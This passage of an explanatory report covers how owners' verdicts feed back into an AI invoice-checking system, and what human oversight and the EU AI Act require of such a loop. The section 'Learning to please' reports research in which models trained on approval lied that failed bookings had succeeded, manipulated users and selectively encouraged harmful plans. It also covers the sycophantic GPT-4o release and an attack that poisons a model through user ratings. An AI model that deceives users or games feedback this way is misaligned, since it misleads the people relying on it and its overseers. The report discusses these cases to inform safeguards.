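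The 2022 study suggests that such corrections are valuable. It compared two models that at first produced about the same number of wrong records. One had a 20% false positive rate, but a random half of its false alarms were kept out of the record. The other had a 10% rate, and all its false alarms entered the record. The first model deteriorated less. Random correction removed some of the model's most confident mistakes as well as borderline ones, while the stricter cut-off removed only borderline errors.

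Keeping old, reliable data helps too. Frequent updates did much more harm than rare ones when models discarded older data, but no more harm when they retrained on everything since the start. Software for detecting corrupted records was less useful, and none of the methods beat chance on the credit data. In the 2020 study, the best remedy was to leave out every new case the model had flagged. For the invoice system, that would remove most of the known double payments from the new training data, so the firm would do better to retrain on independently checked findings.

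The opposite problem occurs when a correct warning prevents the event it predicts. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. If staff respond and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. The researchers ran simulations informed by surveys and chart reviews for 100 consecutive alerts. They estimated that each retraining would reduce AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. Removing patients who had an alert and no bad outcome from the training data may reduce the damage. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that updating a risk score that already guides interventions can make its probabilities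 inaccurate.

In the accounts department, the system might flag a double payment, leading the supplier to refund it. The owner might then dismiss the finding as no longer applicable. If the analyst treats every dismissed finding as an error when training the system, the system will learn to stop reporting such payments. The reason codes prevent this if the training program uses them.

Overall accuracy can also hide a growing bias. The 2022 study *Data Feedback Loops* tested image classifiers that learned partly from their own labels as the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. Accuracy improved by 2.4% when the models supplied half of the new labels and by 1.6% when they supplied 80%, but the models labelled a growing share of images as dogs. An analyst should therefore check the overall error rate and also compare the mix of findings with the mix of problems in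 a random sample.

### Learning to please

A model that learns from an owner's verdicts after she has been swayed will copy her mistakes. If its developers also reward it whenever she confirms a finding, it may learn to cause those mistakes, because a convincing false finding gets the same reward as a true one.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to earn approval from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned an error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

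In another task, simulated users asked for support with harmful plans, such as drug use. Only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging these plans. The model learned to identify those users from clues about their character and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Such behaviour would barely show up in average scores, and standard sycophancy tests often found no change.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a second model remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Adding ordinary safety training didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data.

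The users were other language models, and the researchers designed the tasks to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice. The models were also small by current standards. Newer models are better at resisting pressure within a conversation, but that doesn't show what they would learn from months of training on approval. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people in which Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback can lead models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right.

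The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that similar problems can get past a company's tests. OpenAI says each change in the update had looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI now says it will block a release over such concerns even when the user tests look good.

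OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both in training and in the kind of user test it runs before a release. Such a test can't reliably detect a model that has learned to get good ratings. Similarly, a firm that trains its invoice system on confirmations can't use a higher confirmation rate as proof that the system has improved.

Factual findings are safer than general chat because somebody can check them. The closest comparison is the booking task, where the booking had either succeeded or failed and the model misled simulated users who couldn't see which. Checking every finding against the bank statement makes an owner harder to mislead, but an owner who relies on the system's summary is in much the same position as those users.

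Rewarding the system for confirmed findings could distort what it reports, even if it never makes a false claim. It could raise its confirmation rate by reporting only obvious cases or by leaving out evidence that a payment was correct. If the head of accounts tends to dismiss findings about payments she approved, the system could learn from her verdicts to stop reporting those payments, even with no information about her motives.

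The firm should therefore train the system on independently checked outcomes and use the owner's reactions mainly to improve the wording. It could also wait two or three months before using any verdict for training, because a verdict from April may change when the supplier's statement arrives in May. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation of the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

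### Corrections from a hostile user

Owners may give wrong answers by mistake, and other people may give them deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which a user changes a language model's behaviour for everyone using only ordinary prompts and ratings. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, even when the training data also contained honest feedback.

A simple suppression rule is even easier to abuse. If the software mutes findings about a supplier after five straight dismissals, a clerk who pays invented invoices from that supplier needs only five clicks to hide the rest. The firm can limit this by deciding who may write to each part of the shared record:

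- Only the named owner, or a colleague to whom she has passed the finding, can give a verdict on it.
- A change that affects other people's findings, such as muting a supplier, needs approval from someone who doesn't handle that supplier's payments.
- Emails and invoices from suppliers can serve as evidence, but the software can't turn their text into a verdict or a stored instruction.
- No single person's verdicts can make up more than a fixed share of the data for a shared rule or model.

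These limits slow honest corrections as well, so the firm could let an owner's verdict settle her own finding immediately and delay only its effect on everyone else. The last limit is difficult for a small firm where one person gives nearly all the verdicts, so that firm could instead use only verdicts that an auditor has checked.

If one person repeatedly dismisses findings about one supplier, especially without attaching documents, that is a reason to investigate. The dismissals may be honest, since the supplier may really send two similar invoices each month. If they turn out to be dishonest, the analyst should withdraw any rule or retrained model that relied on them.

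### Changes in the owner

The owner changes too. In the 2020 study, Adam and colleagues mention *automation complacency*, in which clinicians rely on a system more than they should because it has been right in the past. As her trust grows, the head of accounts might confirm 70% of untrue findings instead of 60%. If the system's precision fell from 50% to 30% over the same period, her confirmation rate would still rise from 75% to 76%.

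People can also lose trust when a system gets worse, but this protects the firm only if they have accurate information. Adam and colleagues simulated doctors whose trust fell as the model's measured false positive rate rose. This loss of trust slowed the damage for one type of model. For another, the cut-off rose with each update, which lowered the false positive rate on the old data used for the measurement. The simulated doctors then trusted the model more, so adjusting their trust gave little protection. The firm should therefore show the owner error rates from recent independent checks, and repeat the planted cases every few months to see whether she has become less critical.

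An owner may also lose skill at finding problems unaided, because she gets less practice. This could happen to a head of accounts who used to search the ledger herself but now checks only what the system flags. Her attention may also narrow, so that after a year of findings about repeated invoice numbers, she might check the numbers carefully and overlook a supplier that has quietly raised its prices. Neither change would necessarily affect her verdicts, so the log could look normal until the system broke down or a new kind of error appeared.

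But she may also learn from the findings what to look for, as some of Amazon's developers seem to have learned from their warnings. To find out which effect is stronger, the firm could ask her twice a year to search 50 old invoices without the system. Ten might contain known errors, including some of a kind that the system never reports. She should take the first test before the system arrives, so that the firm has a baseline. With only ten errors, a fall from eight found to six could easily be chance, so the firm should look at several tests together. If her results keep falling, she could regularly search a small batch of invoices before seeing any findings, which would give her practice and add blind labels to the log.

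## How far the loop counts as human oversight

Whether a firm's head of accounts oversees its invoice system depends on what oversight means. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors how a system operates, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Oversight is *meaningful* if it improves the decisions instead of being a formality, and *effective* if it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm.

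The head of accounts evaluates findings, which is one part of human oversight. To do the rest, she would need five things, and the loop provides some of them more fully than others.

| Requirement | What the loop gives her | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | The two ledger entries, and any documents she can find | The system chooses what she sees first |
| Competence | She knows the suppliers and the deliveries | Some findings need other expertise |
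| Time | Whatever the firm allows | The system can produce more findings than she can check |
| Authority to refuse | She can dismiss any finding | She can't change or stop the system |
| Knowledge of what the system didn't report | Nothing | The log contains only what the system flagged |

The firm can fix most of this by paying for the 69 hours a quarter that careful checking takes and by letting her suspend a type of finding until the analyst has looked at it. The loop lacks the information in the last row by design, and only a separate audit of unflagged invoices can supply it. Without that audit, the firm shouldn't claim that she oversees the system, because she only reviews its findings.

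### Verdicts before and after the consequences

In the basic loop, nothing happens to a payment until the owner answers, so her verdict can prevent harm. The EU supervisor considers this stage of oversight the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

Suppose the firm instead lets the software freeze all payments to a supplier as soon as it flags one. If the head of accounts dismisses the finding four days later, her verdict releases the money and corrects the log, but the supplier has waited four days and may have held back a delivery. Late verdicts still help the firm measure errors and repair the system, but they work as a safeguard only where the firm can undo what the software did. It can't, for example, take back a report to the police that accuses a supplier of fraud.

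A finding can also have consequences that nobody ordered. If colleagues can read a finding that mentions possible fraud before the owner has ruled on it, they may start treating the supplier with suspicion. The log should therefore record when the first known consequence began, next to the time of the verdict, so that the analyst can count how often the owner ruled before that consequence began.

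She gives no verdict on the 9,000 unflagged invoices. If the clerks stopped comparing invoices themselves when the system arrived, no one checks the invoices it passes, so the software is already deciding those cases.

### When advice becomes a decision

A default setting can turn an advisory system into one that makes decisions, without any change to the model. Suppose the firm wants to clear its 400 unanswered findings and has the software demand a refund whenever the owner hasn't replied within ten days. Before the change, the software sent demands only for the 420 findings she had confirmed, and the audit suggests that about 42 of those were untrue. Now it sends 820 demands, about 202 of them based on untrue findings, and nobody has judged 400 of the findings.

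If unanswered findings instead expire after ten days, that default also decides the outcome, because the firm gives up its claim to about 240 real double payments. It is safer to keep the findings open and pass the largest to a colleague.

Advice can also become a decision if the owner confirms nearly everything. A high confirmation rate doesn't prove this, since an owner who confirms 98% of findings may be right if 98% are true. Planted cases can test whether her answers depend on the facts. An owner who confirms 90% of true findings and 60% of untrue ones stops 40 of every 100 untrue findings. An owner who confirms 99% of true findings and 97% of untrue ones stops only 3, and the firm would get almost the same results without her. The gap between the two rates is 30 points for the first owner and 2 for the second, and the firm would have to combine the planted cases from several quarters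 to measure a gap as small as 2 points.

The EU supervisor lists as flawed the assumption that there is no automated decision-making if a person supervises the system. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if a lender draws strongly on the score. The ruling concerns decisions about individuals, so it wouldn't cover most invoices, but it shows that calling a system "advisory" may not settle its legal status.

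A firm can at least make such changes deliberate. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for testing AI advice in chemical plants, distinguishes three levels of authority. An advisory system may explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation. A supervised system may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous system may propose actions within fixed limits. A system's authority can be reduced during an incident, for instance when the evidence is poor, but it can't be increased on the basis of the model's own claim that stronger action is necessary.

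An accounts department could write the permitted level next to each kind of finding and require a named manager's approval to raise it, so moving to automatic refund demands would need that manager's signature. The framework has only two example plants so far and doesn't test whether such levels prevent drift in a real workplace.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. He starts from evidence that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Checking an algorithm can be harder than making the decision unaided, because the reviewer has to judge both the case and how far to trust the output.

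Green adds that if review doesn't work, requiring it gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty system and answer critics by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. The EU supervisor calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from Madeleine Elish. The reviewer takes the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

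Reviewers may also have little chance to do better. *Green*, a university news item (Hindi, 2025), quotes a source as saying that they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Newer evidence partly supports him. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make an AI shopping assistant produce harmful or misleading answers, with and without help from other AI agents. With help, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted, with little change, the agents' assessments of what had gone wrong and the draft reports the agents wrote. A report with a person's name on it may therefore contain little of that person's judgement. Frequent acceptance doesn't prove carelessness, because many of the assessments may have been correct.

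The earlier studies of ad reviewers and hospital alerts also partly support Green, but the ad reviewers rejected most of the findings they could check quickly. His first claim is therefore strongest where checking is slow and the reviewer has no independent evidence.

A defender of human review can reply that recorded overrides make failures visible. If the owner dismisses hundreds of findings and cites documents to support the dismissals, the vendor can't plausibly claim that the system is almost always right. Green himself calls for tracking overrides.

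In the invoice example, the overrides by the head of accounts exposed about 64 of the estimated 286 false findings (22%) and none of the missed payments. Someone who relied on the overrides alone would think the system much better than it is. The record answers Green's objection only if the firm also audits it and somebody has a duty to act on the results.

Green would move the main responsibility from the reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public could then examine and reject the plan. This process would be excessive for an invoice checker, but a firm can follow the same order. It can test the people who will use the system on planted cases and, if they let most of the untrue findings through, decline to count their review as a safeguard.

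The firm should also decide in advance who is responsible for which mistakes. The maintainer is responsible for a false finding, and the owner is responsible for a wrong confirmation only if she had the documents, time and training to do better. If the firm gave her 17 hours for 50 hours of work, management should answer for much of the result.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. A tool that looks for double payments would normally fall outside this group. It could count as high-risk if the firm meant it to evaluate the clerks' performance, because the Act lists evaluating workers as a high-risk use.

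The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A loop that keeps changing an older system could therefore bring it under the Act, though rewording a message is unlikely to be enough.

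The Omnibus left the articles on logs, oversight, accuracy and deployers unchanged. Article 12, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system both after sale and in use. A finding log with owners' verdicts would serve these purposes well, but Article 12 doesn't generally require verdicts. A firm could comply with technical records that don't show whether a finding was true.

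According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The confirmation loop lets the owner override the system, but she can stop it only if the firm adds a way to do so. The loop also gives her a poor view of the system's limits, because she never sees what it missed.

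The same article requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system. This is a weak standard, because an owner can attend training on automation bias and still confirm 97% of untrue findings. The article doesn't require anyone to measure that rate.

The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

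Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. An invoice system would create one if it retrained on confirmations that its own output had influenced.

Article 26 concerns deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Springlex's copy, deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a finding log, because an analyst couldn't compare this spring's errors with last spring's.

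Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot necessary corrections. Owners' verdicts are an obvious source if the deployer passes them on. The earlier text, shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027.

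It also softened a duty that covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

### Who may read the log

A finding log can be used to learn from mistakes, hold people to account and decide lawsuits, and each use affects what people are willing to write. An analyst studying mistakes needs candid reasons from the owner, such as "I was in a hurry and didn't open the second delivery note". The owner will probably stop writing such things if a manager can quote them in a performance review, and the firm's lawyer may advise her to give no reasons at all if a supplier's lawyer can obtain them.

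IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm and someone questions compliance, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. The owner's conduct as a reviewer may well come up in such a dispute, and the log that exposes the system's faults also documents the owner's mistakes in reviewing its findings.

Public authorities may have a right to see the loop's records. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises and require companies to keep relevant data. It supervises many systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain them from the provider or the deployer.

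Aviation has a partial solution. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The arrangement doesn't cover accidents or crimes. It encourages candour partly because the organisation that receives the reports can't punish anyone.

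The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals a similar protection. It keeps the analyses they prepare for specialised safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but courts can still obtain the patient's medical record.

An accounts department could divide its log in the same way. Auditors and managers could see the claim, the documents, the verdicts and their dates. The analyst would receive the discussion of why somebody made a mistake, with names removed, and the firm would promise not to use it in performance reviews unless it suspected dishonesty. In a firm with only one head of accounts, removing her name wouldn't conceal her identity, so an outside auditor might have to hold these notes.

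Such a promise also has legal limits. Both American schemes are based in law, but a firm can't stop a court from ordering it to hand over its notes. Once a dispute is likely, deleting the notes may be unlawful. Owners should know about these limits before they write any notes.

Confidential reports can't replace the log, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. A department that files a hundred reports could be careless, or it could be honest about mistakes that other departments don't report.

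### Findings the owner cannot judge alone

Suppose the system reports that a foreign supplier wrongly charged the firm 2,000 euros in value added tax. The head of accounts knows the supplier and has the invoice, but she isn't an expert in cross-border tax. If the screen offers only "confirm", "correct" and "dismiss", she has to guess, and the log will record her guess as a verdict. The screen should also let her pass the finding to someone qualified.

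An owner who can't tell whether a finding is right can still decide what to do in the meantime. Misra and colleagues score an AI system's diagnosis separately from the action it proposes, and they treat "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when evidence is poor or authority is insufficient. Similarly, an owner may not know whether a tax was due, but she can see that waiting a week before paying it costs little and is easy to reverse.

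Reproducible evidence can let a manager who can't read the code check some findings herself. For a suspected bug, this could be a small test she can run that fails on the current code and passes once the bug is fixed. The four practitioners whom Park, Barreto and colleagues interviewed about AI-assisted audits wanted something similar. They asked which areas an audit had covered and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix.

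Running a test doesn't prove that it is the right test, as Alenezi's experiment showed. If the same model wrote the finding and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding. In the tax example, the system could show its calculation step by step and still have applied the wrong country's rule.

An expert can check whether the system chose the right rule, and may not need to examine every finding to do so. If 40 findings rest on one tax rule, she can review the rule once, and the head of accounts can then check whether each invoice meets the rule's conditions. For findings that depend on individual circumstances, the expert should form her own opinion from the documents before she sees the system's conclusion.

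Suppose a tax adviser charges 150 euros an hour and needs half an hour to check a finding, so each check costs 75 euros. If a finding has a 20% chance of recovering 2,000 euros, checking it recovers 400 euros on average. At the same 20% chance, checking a finding for less than 375 euros costs more than it recovers on average. The firm could send the adviser a random sample of these smaller findings to learn how often they are true. The rest should stay unanswered, and the software shouldn't demand refunds for them by default.
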